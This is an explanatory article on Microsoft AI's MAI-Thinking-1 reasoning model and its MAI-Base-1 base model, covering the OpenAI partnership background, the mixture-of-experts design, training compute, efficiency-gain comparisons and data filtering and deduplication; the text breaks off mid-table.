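# MAI-Thinking-1: Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model

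## What Microsoft announced in June 2026

MAI-Thinking-1 is a large language model that Microsoft presented on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference. Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman, built it as a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model has about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), of which about 35 billion are active at any moment. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a 600-page document.

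Suleyman told the Build audience that the model was for reasoning and software engineering (transcript in Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). At first only selected customers could use it, through a private preview on Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform for finding, testing and running AI models. A public preview followed.

Two of Microsoft AI's three main launch claims compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic models. Microsoft AI described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6, at about 53%, on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make working changes to real software projects. It also reported that professional raters preferred the model's answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. The third claim was that Microsoft AI had trained the model without distillation from other companies' models, that is, without using their outputs as training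 data.

All of these claims came from Microsoft, and because the model was in closed preview, few people outside the company could check them that day. Microsoft compared the model's coding performance with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, in February, as Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) noted.

Microsoft AI announced six other models alongside MAI-Thinking-1: MAI-Code-1-Flash for programming, MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash for making and editing pictures, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 for turning speech into text, and MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash for generating speech.

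### Why Microsoft wanted a model of its own

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner and investor since 2019, and it built its Copilot assistants largely on OpenAI's models. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that, in exchange for this access, the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train any one model. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn. The ban on AGI research would have run until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. In the meantime, Microsoft worked on smaller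 language models and on image and voice software, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners and gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. One cap on computing power remained. It applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed, and the companies set it well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. On a plain reading, the cap gave Microsoft a reason to keep OpenAI's technology out of its most ambitious models, since it didn't apply to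 models built without that technology.

Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year and would need several more years to get fully onto that path. Goldman and Kahn gave no figure for the old cap, so it is hard to say whether a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1 would have exceeded it.

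Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026, five weeks before Build. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology, which still ran until 2032, was no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a total cap. A source cited by CNBC put the rate at 20% (Quartz, 2026). The amendment made an in-house model more valuable to Microsoft, because its cloud competitors could now offer the same OpenAI products. But it came too late to have prompted MAI-Thinking-1, which had taken many months to build.

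Microsoft can also charge developers less because it owns both the model and the data centres that run it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* noted. The company did not break with OpenAI, and Suleyman told eWeek in *Microsoft AI CEO* that the two were still partners.

Microsoft AI was already training large models before the October agreement, though not yet ones that ranked near the top. *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (Microsoft AI, 2025), published on 28 August 2025, presented MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model (a general-purpose model on which a company can build many products) that the division had trained from start to finish. Microsoft AI trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and meant it for everyday questions in Copilot. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reported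 that the model entered the rankings of LMArena, a site where members of the public compare models' answers, in 13th place.

At Build, Suleyman called MAI-Thinking-1 "our first reasoning model", which is true of his division but not of Microsoft as a whole. More than a year earlier, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) had introduced a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from Microsoft's Phi family of small models. That model was trained to reason using demonstrations generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first reasoning model trained without an outside teacher model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the 109-page technical report that accompanied the launch, describes it a little more carefully as "our first in-house reasoning model".

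### How a model of this kind works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A short, common word is usually a single token, while a long or rare one like "untranslatable" might be split into "un", "translat" and "able". MAI-Thinking-1 uses OpenAI's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft AI had seen somewhat better results with its own vocabularies, but it kept OpenAI's because it fitted Microsoft AI's existing tools.

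The model's parameters determine what it does with those tokens. A formula that estimates a flat's rent as a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre has two parameters, the fixed sum and the rate. Training it means adjusting both until the formula fits a list of known rents. MAI-Base-1, the base model from which Microsoft AI made MAI-Thinking-1, has 962 billion parameters.

Sending every token through all 962 billion parameters would be slow and expensive, so MAI-Base-1 uses a mixture of experts. This design splits parts of the network into parallel sub-networks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 experts, and a small component called the router picks eight for each token. The token "cosine" in a geometry proof may go to a different eight than the token "simmer" in a recipe. The router learns which experts to pick during training, and engineers don't assign subjects to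 the experts. Including the parts of the network that every token passes through, the model uses about 34.7 billion parameters for each token, or 3.6% of the total.

Microsoft AI can call a trillion-parameter model "medium-sized" because the amount of computation per token depends on the active parameters. All the experts still have to be kept in memory, since the next token may need any of them. A customer running the model on its own machines would therefore need far more memory than the "medium-sized" label suggests.

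Training began with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. If the text reads "she waited for the kettle to boil", training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "boil" more likely after the preceding words. Microsoft AI pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, using about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A shorter stage, mid-training, added 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code. The resulting model, MAI-Base-1, contained a great deal of knowledge but had not yet been trained to respond as an assistant. Given an exam question, a base model may well produce another question instead of an answer, because exam papers often list questions one after another.

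Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the model try tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that score best. For example, the model might be asked sixteen times how many prime numbers lie below 20. A program checks each attempt against the right answer, eight, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to count primes, but the method needs a great many tasks that can be marked reliably, and much of the effort in building MAI-Thinking-1 went into supplying them.

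This process produced a reasoning model. An ordinary language model asked for 17 times 24 tries to produce 408 straight away. A reasoning model first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then adds them. These written steps are its chain of thought, and they help because each step is easier to get right than the whole problem. Many developers give a model worked examples of such reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Microsoft AI reports that its model had seen none and had to learn this method through trial and error.

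Worked examples usually come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Phi-4-reasoning, trained with o3-mini as its teacher, shows why the method is popular. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, it outperformed a distilled model five times its size, with 70 billion parameters, on a range of reasoning tasks. Microsoft AI concedes that models gain ability faster this way, but objects that a distilled model stays tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. That worry is reasonable, but the launch post gives no experimental evidence for it. In the keynote, Suleyman also made a commercial argument, linking the absence of distillation to a record of the model's data that business customers could trust.

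He also used the phrase "zero distillation", which is an overstatement if taken literally. Microsoft AI repeatedly retrained its model on the outputs of its own earlier versions, a practice known as self-distillation. It also trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for software work, and for helpfulness and safety, and distilled them into one. The technical report only rules out distillation from third-party models, and that narrower claim can be true.

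Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Microsoft AI reports a score of 97% on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it without any judgement. But the questions in public benchmarks leak. Microsoft AI found that nearly all of them appear many times on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, typically with the solutions attached. A model that has read the answers in training can score well from memory. The company removed the copies it could find, called its methods imperfect, and wrote private tests for its own daily use.

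### The "hill-climbing machine"

Those private tests are central to what Microsoft calls "hill climbing". In computer science, the term means searching for a good solution by making a small change, keeping it if the result improves, undoing it if not, and repeating. Microsoft AI uses the term for its entire development process, from collecting data and building training software to designing rewards and testing for safety. MAI-Thinking-1 is the first model to come out of this process.

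During pre-training, engineers proposed changes such as a new arrangement of experts or a new source of text. The team generally tested each change on a series of smaller models of several sizes, because trying it on the full model would cost far too much. It then compared them with a series built on the current best design, the baseline. Several sizes were necessary because an improvement that looks good in a small model often shrinks or disappears in a large one.

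The comparison measures the efficiency gain, which is how many times as much training compute the baseline would need to match the new design's result. A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more compute, and a gain below 1 means that the new design is less efficient. If the gain holds up as the models grow, Microsoft AI accepts the change, which becomes part of the baseline for the next proposal.

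Microsoft AI kept Wikipedia's raw markup in its training data because training on it gave better results than training on articles with the markup stripped out. The raw version did better even though it is full of brackets and templates and is about three times as long as the text a reader sees.

The method depends on how Microsoft AI defines a better model. To rank candidate designs in pre-training, the company combines nearly 40 private tests into one score, in which coding counts for 50%, science and engineering for 17.5%, mathematics for 17.5%, general knowledge for 10% and languages other than English for 5%. A change that improved coding but slightly worsened the model's Portuguese could therefore count as an improvement. This weighting is a legitimate choice for a company with a large business in software tools, and it fits the target uses Suleyman named for the model.

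Other developers also test changes on small models before they commit to large ones, and Microsoft AI traces the efficiency measure to research on scaling from 2020 and 2022. Microsoft's claim is more about how rigorously and widely it applies the method. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, extended the term to the laboratory itself, an organisation of small teams with "falsifiable goals over short time periods" that improves with each cycle. The company has since applied the idea to its products. In Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, the tests come from the software that customers use, and the aim is a small, cheap model that can do a job which used to need a bigger one.

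## Designing and pre-training the base model

MAI-Base-1 is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents each token as a list of 6,656 numbers and passes the list through 78 layers, each of which adjusts it. It then compares the final list with an entry for every token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability of coming next. Most of the design choices in between save computation, memory or traffic between chips. Microsoft AI's technical report gives enough of the model's dimensions for outsiders to estimate how much several of these choices save.

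### A token's path through the model

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the word "tenant" on page 40 of a lease can pick up the tenant's name from page 1. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and holds most of the model's parameters.

Attention requires much more computation in long texts, because the model compares every token with all those before it. To reduce this, five of every six layers in MAI-Base-1 are local and look back only 512 tokens, a little over a page. Every sixth layer is global and covers the whole text. Microsoft AI took this pattern from Google's Gemma 3, and it gives the model 65 local layers and 13 global ones. The local layers also receive explicit information about the order of the tokens. Microsoft AI left this out of the global layers because it found that they worked about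 as well without it and needed less computation.

The local layers save a great deal of memory once people use the model. While it writes an answer, a language model stores some numbers for each earlier token in every attention layer, so that it need not work them out again. MAI-Base-1 makes this store smaller in a second way too. Each of its attention layers has 80 "heads", parallel units that can each pick up a different kind of connection between tokens, and the 80 heads share eight sets of stored numbers. At two bytes per number, the store for one conversation of full length comes to about 14 gigabytes. It would take about 84 gigabytes if all 78 layers were global, and about 840 if the heads did not share either. (These three figures are calculated from the published dimensions and do not come from Microsoft.)

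The feed-forward parts of the model's 78 layers alternate between dense and expert. In the dense half, every token uses all the weights. In the other half, the experts sit on different chips, so the model has to send each token's list of numbers to the eight experts that the router picks. It compresses the list from 6,656 numbers to 3,072 before sending it, and expands the result on the way back. This more than halves the traffic and makes each expert smaller. The router uses the uncompressed list, so it loses no information when choosing experts.

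Adding up the parameters implied by these dimensions gives 34.7 billion active parameters and 962 billion in total, matching the figures Microsoft AI reports. Each expert has about 47 million parameters, so 512 experts in each of 39 layers come to 942 billion, or 98% of the model. A token uses eight experts per layer, about 14.7 billion parameters in all. Both totals also include 11.7 billion parameters for attention, 5.2 billion for the dense layers, and 3.1 billion for the vocabulary, the routers and the compression.

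If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Microsoft AI found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little, and that counting tokens across the whole batch of training text, rather than separately on each chip, mattered much more. An early version of the design also capped the number of tokens an expert could take and dropped the excess. Microsoft AI later removed the cap, partly because dropping even a few tokens could change which balancing method performed best in an experiment.

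The team traced another imbalance to the start of training. With random starting values, the attention layers did little more than average the preceding tokens. This made the tokens look alike, so the router sent them to the same experts. In Microsoft AI's illustration, the busiest expert received almost four times an even share of tokens. Setting the attention layers' output to zero at the start reduced this to about 1.6 times, and the resulting models were both better and more evenly loaded.

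### Comparing designs on smaller models

Microsoft AI made such choices on its series of smaller models, which it calls a scaling ladder. The number of layers in each model determines all its other dimensions. The smallest model has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. MAI-Base-1 differs slightly from the largest model because a piece of communication software required the length of the compressed list to be a multiple of 512. Microsoft AI therefore shortened the list from 3,328 numbers to 3,072 and adjusted the experts to match.

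The team scores each model by its loss on text the model has not seen. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A probability of 0.5 for that token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The test texts include Microsoft's private code, worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems and conversations between people and earlier models.

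Microsoft AI gives several reasons for avoiding exam-style questions at this stage, although they would be easier to interpret. The model would have to write out full answers, which takes time and money. Small models often haven't learned how to answer a multiple-choice question, so their scores are a poor measure of what they know. Formatting can also affect scores. MBPP, a common programming test, mixes two conventions for marking the end of a line, which can lower a model's score even if it is no worse at programming. Loss avoids these problems, but it measures prediction and not the ability to solve a problem. Microsoft AI calls it "a fundamental open challenge" to find the pre-training measures that best predict later performance.

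For each baseline design, the team fits a curve that relates loss to training cost:

L = A C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C the cost, usually counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent. A sets how far above that floor the curve starts, and α sets how quickly it falls. If a candidate design reaches a loss of L' at a cost of C', the team reads the curve backwards to find what the baseline would have had to spend to get there, written f⁻¹(L'). The efficiency gain is that amount divided by what the candidate spent:

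EG = f⁻¹(L') / C'

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 1, E is 1 and α is 0.25, and that compute is measured in units of some fixed number of operations. A baseline model that uses 16 units reaches a loss of 1.50, and a new design that also uses 16 units reaches 1.48. The baseline would need (1/0.48)⁴, or about 18.8 units, to reach 1.48, so the efficiency gain is 18.8/16, or about 1.18. The improvement of 0.02 in the loss is equivalent to using 18% more compute. Now suppose that both designs get 256 units, and that the baseline reaches 1.250 and the new design 1.249. The gain shrinks to about 1.02, which gives Microsoft AI little reason to adopt the change.

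The inverted curve gets steeper as the loss approaches its floor, E. A small error in the estimate of E can then greatly change the calculated gain, especially for the largest models, which matter most.

Microsoft AI runs most of its architecture tests with 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter, but it trained MAI-Base-1 with about 865. It trained the model for longer than is efficient in order to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A result from the ladder therefore has to hold for a model bigger than the test models and for a much longer training run, which it does not always do. In an earlier generation, a mixture of training data that beat the alternatives on smaller models did worse than them on larger ones.

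#### Experts in every layer, or in every other layer

Microsoft AI chose to alternate dense and expert layers, a choice that depends heavily on how cost is defined. The more common design has experts in every layer. Microsoft AI compared its own design with two versions of the common one, using models of 12 to 30 layers with about the same ratio of total to active parameters.

In one version, each token used eight of 384 experts per layer. Its efficiency gain was 0.94, slightly worse than the alternating design. In the other version, one of the eight was a shared expert that every token used. Its gain was 1.03 when Microsoft AI counted operations, slightly better than the alternating design, but only 0.82 when it counted training time. The alternating design could reach the same loss in 82% of the time because the chips spent less of it waiting. Microsoft AI chose the alternating design.

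That was a reasonable decision, but it depended on the software Microsoft AI had at the time. The company says that well-established designs often look better than new ones only because engineers have had longer to tune them, which is why it normally counts operations. The largest model in this test also had only 2.6 billion active parameters, about a thirteenth as many as MAI-Base-1.

Microsoft AI has since reversed the choice. On 15 October 2026, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presented MAI-Base-2, a larger successor with experts in every layer. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, this became possible after engineers improved how the software manages memory and divides work between experts. The share of the chips' computing capacity that the expert layers used rose from 24% to 35%. That speed-up of almost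 half in those layers is about enough to cancel a deficit of 0.82, though the two numbers come from different models.

#### How many experts

Microsoft AI also varied the total number of experts while keeping eight active per token. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19 on the weighted average of the tests, and 1,024 gave about 1.35. At 1,024 experts, general knowledge had the largest gain, at 1.41, and languages other than English had the smallest, at 1.13. A plausible reason knowledge benefited most is that more experts provide more room to store facts, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

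These gains account only for operations, not memory. With 1,024 experts, Microsoft AI would have got about 14% more out of each operation than with 512, but the model would have had about 1.9 trillion parameters to keep in memory. Microsoft AI chose 512 to balance quality against the cost of training and running the model.

#### From one generation to the next

The design of MAI-Base-1 went through five main generations. Microsoft AI reports the efficiency of the last four, which it trained on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The third generation, which dropped the cap on tokens per expert, had an efficiency gain of 1.40 over the second. The fourth went from 192 experts to 512, introduced the compression and reached 1.69. The fifth, which became MAI-Base-1, was larger but no more efficient by this measure. Microsoft AI notes that it also made other changes, so the gains don't come only from the ones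 it lists.

Nearly every redesign slowed the chips down at first. The fourth generation's smaller experts gave each chip many more small jobs to start, and the share of its capacity in use fell from 22% to 16%. Faster attention software and other fixes brought it back to 20%. To deal with a memory problem in the fifth generation, the engineers first spread the parameters more thinly across the chips, but the chips spent too long fetching parameters from one another. Moving some intermediate results to the computers' ordinary memory solved this, and utilization rose from 18% to 20%. Allowing for the fall in utilization from 22% to 20%, the gain of 1.69 made each hour of chip time worth about one and a half times as much in the fifth generation as in the second.

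### The training run

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 in three phases, with longer inputs each time:

| Phase | Tokens | Longest input, in tokens | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, first phase | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, second phase | 150 billion | 262,144 | 4,096 |

Training on shorter pieces of text first saves money, because the global attention layers make far more comparisons in a long piece than in a short one. The model learns most of what it knows from the shorter pieces, and only the last 0.4% of the tokens come in full-length pieces.

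The chips were at a single site in Phoenix, Arizona. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, but Microsoft AI used 64 per rack and kept the other eight as spares. Each rack held all 512 experts of each expert layer, eight per chip. Tokens could therefore reach any expert without leaving the rack, where the connections are fastest. The slower network between racks was needed only to keep the 128 racks synchronized.

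Pre-training updated the model's parameters about 224,000 times, once per batch of 134 million tokens. Microsoft AI gradually reduced the size of the updates to a tenth of their peak. Developers often go down to a hundredth, but models that stopped at a tenth did better after reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI also used dropout, switching off a random 15% of each layer's output during training. It says such a high rate is not standard practice, as far as it knows, but it improved results on the ladder.

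The loss spiked several times early in the run and recovered quickly each time, without Microsoft AI skipping any data or changing any settings. The spikes mainly affected code and coincided with times when the router was sending a large share of the tokens to a few experts. Microsoft AI reports only that the imbalance and the spikes occurred together, so the cause is uncertain. It published the loss curve without smoothing, so the spikes are visible.

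#### Utilization and lost time

During the run, the chips did useful arithmetic at about 20% of their rated speed. Microsoft AI calculated this figure using the chips' rating for 16-bit numbers, 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process faster, so the figure somewhat overstates their efficiency. But it also leaves out operations that the chips repeated to save memory, so they were busier than it suggests.

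Some of the lost speed was deliberate, because Microsoft AI wanted two runs with the same settings on the same hardware to produce identical models, down to the last bit. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the same sum in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The engineers fixed the order everywhere and turned off an Nvidia feature that speeds up sums across chips. This let them tell a real change in the model from the effects of a faulty chip or a software bug. The trade seems fair, since the company bases its decisions on differences of a few per cent between experiments.

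Microsoft AI also reports 90% "goodput", the time a run would ideally take divided by the time it took. The run lost 51 hours in total. It lost 18 of them because chips ran more slowly than they should have, due to network trouble, memory shortages, failing hardware or saving backups. Training stopped completely for another 14 hours, and the cluster spent 6.5 hours repeating work after returning to a backup. Microsoft AI gives this last item as 15% of the lost time, but 6.5 out of 51 is closer to 13%.

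#### How much computing, and how long

These figures are enough to estimate the size of the run. The estimates here are independent arithmetic, not numbers from Microsoft. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For all three phases this gives:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

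Pre-training alone took about 6.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Its duration can be calculated in two ways, each using different figures from the technical report.

At 20% of their rated speed, 8,192 chips perform about 4.1 × 10^18 operations per second and would finish pre-training in about 18 days. A second estimate uses the lost time. If the 51 lost hours were 10% of the run, the whole run lasted 510 hours, or about 21 days, of which about 19 were productive.

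The 18-day estimate leaves out lost time, so it should be compared with the 19-day one, and the two agree well. The rule of thumb also ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which adds roughly 8% at this input length and would close the gap. However, "about 20%" is too round a number for such a close match to mean much. The check does show that the reported chips, tokens, utilization and lost hours are consistent with one another. If one of them had been off by half, the two durations would have been far apart.

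By the same method, mid-training would have added two or three days. This puts the training run at under a month, but the whole project took far longer. The 7 × 10^24 operations cover only the final run, not the thousands of smaller models that Microsoft AI trained to prepare for it.

### How MAI-Base-1 compared with other base models

Microsoft AI's launch page lists the base model's results separately from the finished model's. To compare base models, Microsoft AI measured how well each one predicted four sets of text. The unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Unlike loss per token, this measure allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

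| Base model | Active / total parameters | Code | Questions and answers | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 685 billion | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Microsoft AI's previous model | 23 / 612 billion | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi-K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
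| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

MAI-Base-1 came second in all four columns. It did better than DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi-K2, a model of almost the same size from the Chinese company Moonshot, but worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters. Its lead over Kimi-K2 is about 1.5% on both code and science, but only 0.2% on mathematics. As in the invented example above, a small difference in prediction can correspond to a considerable amount of computing.

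Microsoft AI's previous model may be the more impressive result. It beat DeepSeek V3.2 on every test with 62% of the active parameters.

Microsoft's choice of tests probably favours its own models, however. As far as Microsoft AI can tell, nobody had trained on the texts. It commissioned three of the sets from outside suppliers, and the fourth is the source code of its own training software. But all four are part of the collection it used to choose its designs and data. Over many rounds it kept whatever improved the score, so MAI-Base-1 should do somewhat better on these texts than on similar ones that played no part in those choices. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no chance to tune their models in this way. That advantage alone could easily explain the narrow lead in mathematics.

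Microsoft AI could also compare its model only with models that anyone can download, because companies that only offer their models over the internet generally don't reveal the probabilities this test needs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini are all missing. Microsoft AI left out its multilingual tests too, because they come from public sources that it had kept out of its own training data but other companies might not have. The four sets are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

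*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the company Magic, gives some idea of how much the choice of tests matters. It used the same unit to measure models on private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Kimi K2 on all three, which agrees with Microsoft's ranking. But Magic also included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Microsoft AI did not. Nemotron was just behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on code and papers but well ahead of it in mathematics, at 0.619 against 0.678. That gap is much larger than any difference between the leading models in Microsoft's table.

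### What changed with MAI-Base-2

By October, Microsoft AI had a new baseline, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. According to Le Monde Informatique, the company trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. That is about three and a half times the chip time used to pre-train MAI-Base-1.

Besides putting experts in every layer, Microsoft AI replaced the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. MAI-Base-1 used AdamW, the standard choice for years. MAI-Base-2 uses Muon, a newer optimizer meant to make training more stable and efficient. Muon needs more communication between chips, so the engineers had to adapt it to limit that overhead.

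Microsoft AI puts the resulting gain in efficiency at between 6.3 and 12.7 times, depending on the test. If this is right and utilization stayed the same, the new methods could produce a model as good as MAI-Base-1 in two to three and a half days on the same 8,192 chips. The gain is much larger than the 1.69 times that Microsoft AI reported for the three redesigns before June, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. Microsoft AI used part of the gain to train a larger model instead of a cheaper one.

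Microsoft also reports, again from its own tests, that MAI-Base-2 needed between 4.2 and 12.3 times fewer operations than DeepSeek V4 Pro to reach similar results, and that it beat every downloadable model in the comparison. Five weeks earlier, Magic had published far larger multiples against the same DeepSeek model, from 45 on research papers to 127 in mathematics. Each company used its own private texts, so these figures can't be used to tell whose method is more efficient. The multiples within each set also vary roughly threefold, so quoting any single one could mislead.

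## Choosing the data, and what "clean" and "no distillation" mean

Microsoft AI built the training text for MAI-Base-1 from web pages, PDFs found on the web, public GitHub code, and books and journals acquired from publishers and other providers. It promoted the finished model to businesses partly by calling this data "clean". In its technical report, Microsoft AI describes how it collected and filtered the data in enough detail to compare that label with what the data contains.

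### From raw pages to training text

Most of the web pages came from Microsoft's own crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Microsoft AI started with about 1.2 trillion pages. It removed adult content, sites on its block lists and pages that broke its policies, which left 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left about 190 billion, 73 billion of them in English. The company put Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, through the same process, which cut it from about 300 billion saved pages to 24 billion.

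A scoring model then rated the English pages for qualities such as accuracy, clear writing and reasoning, and Microsoft AI discarded the lowest-rated 70%. After further filtering based on punctuation and word statistics, 4.6 billion general English pages remained from Microsoft's crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied 38% of these pages, although it started out much smaller than Microsoft's crawl.

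A saved web page contains menus, advertisements and layout code as well as its main text. Standard extraction software strips these out but often loses equations and program code too. Microsoft AI particularly wanted to keep those from science pages, so it wrote its own software for them, which puts equations into a consistent notation and splits each page into sections. A language model then selects which sections to keep. On a page about pendulums, it might keep the derivation of a formula and drop the list of related courses. The model can only keep or delete text, so it adds no writing to the data.

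Microsoft similarly reduced the PDFs, from about 10 billion documents to 620 million. Its text-recognition service extracted their text, and other software removed headers, footers, reference lists and recognition errors.

Microsoft AI arranged the GitHub code as files, commits (saved changes to a project) and pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion about them). For a commit, the model receives the original files as context and trains only on predicting the change. Commits make up 4.5 trillion of the roughly 7 trillion tokens in these three sets, so much of the model's software training data consisted of edits rather than finished programs, which suits a model meant to repair and extend existing code.

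### Removing copies and leaked test questions

Large models memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data, and they learn little from it after the first few repetitions. Microsoft AI found that removing repetition improved both its pre-training measures and later results on reasoning tests. Besides deleting identical pages, it compared pages' underlying templates, because a calculator website, for example, may have thousands of pages that differ only in the numbers. Students also write nearly the same program when a course asks them to search a binary tree. To find such cases, Microsoft AI used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. It kept only a few examples from each cluster of similar texts.

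When the same text appeared in two datasets, Microsoft AI kept it in whichever dataset ranked higher on a fixed list. This complicates experiments on the value of a dataset, because expanding one dataset can move text out of another without adding anything new to the mixture.

Microsoft AI took separate steps to keep leaked test questions out of the training data. It excluded everything from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and from copies of that site. It also searched its other sources for near-copies of test questions and removed the pull requests used in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. In its experiments, data meant to improve coding had sometimes raised scores on obscure general-knowledge questions. Microsoft AI attributes such results to leaked tests, which are common on GitHub.

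### A science-heavy mixture that lost at larger scale

Microsoft AI next had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It had hundreds of datasets and could not try every combination, so it trained several thousand small models, with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters, on different mixtures. It scored them on its weighted collection of private tests.

The best data mixture for small models is not always the best for large ones, as Microsoft AI had found with an earlier generation of models. It had prepared two mixtures, one with about 50% code and the other with much more science. Models with 5 billion active parameters predicted unseen scientific text better when trained on the science-heavy mixture, as expected. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens and changing only the proportions. The science-heavy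 model did better on the same science test at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training and stayed ahead.

Two sources of high-quality science text contained many near-copies and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture, or about 2.4 trillion tokens over the whole run, but only 0.3% of the code-heavy one. Microsoft AI suspects that this text helped small models a lot, while larger models needed more variety.

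The explanation fits what Microsoft AI found about repeated text, but the experiment can't confirm it. The two mixtures differed in many other proportions, and large models may learn more about science from code than small ones do. A third run without the two suspect sources would help test the explanation, but Microsoft AI does not report one. It would have taken a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, each large run took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, or 40% of what MAI-Base-1 later needed.

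After this, Microsoft AI paid more attention to how quickly each mixture improved with scale, and limited each dataset to eight repetitions. It chose the final mixture by alternately adjusting the proportions within one category, such as the ratio of files to commits, and the balance between categories. It then retrained the best few candidates with about 2.8 times as much computation, and this time the same mixture performed best. This is encouraging, but 2.8 times is a small step, and the earlier reversal appeared between models whose active parameters differed more than fourfold.

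### The final mixture and its cut-off dates

| Source | Distinct text available (trillion tokens) | Text used in training (trillion tokens) | Share of training | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
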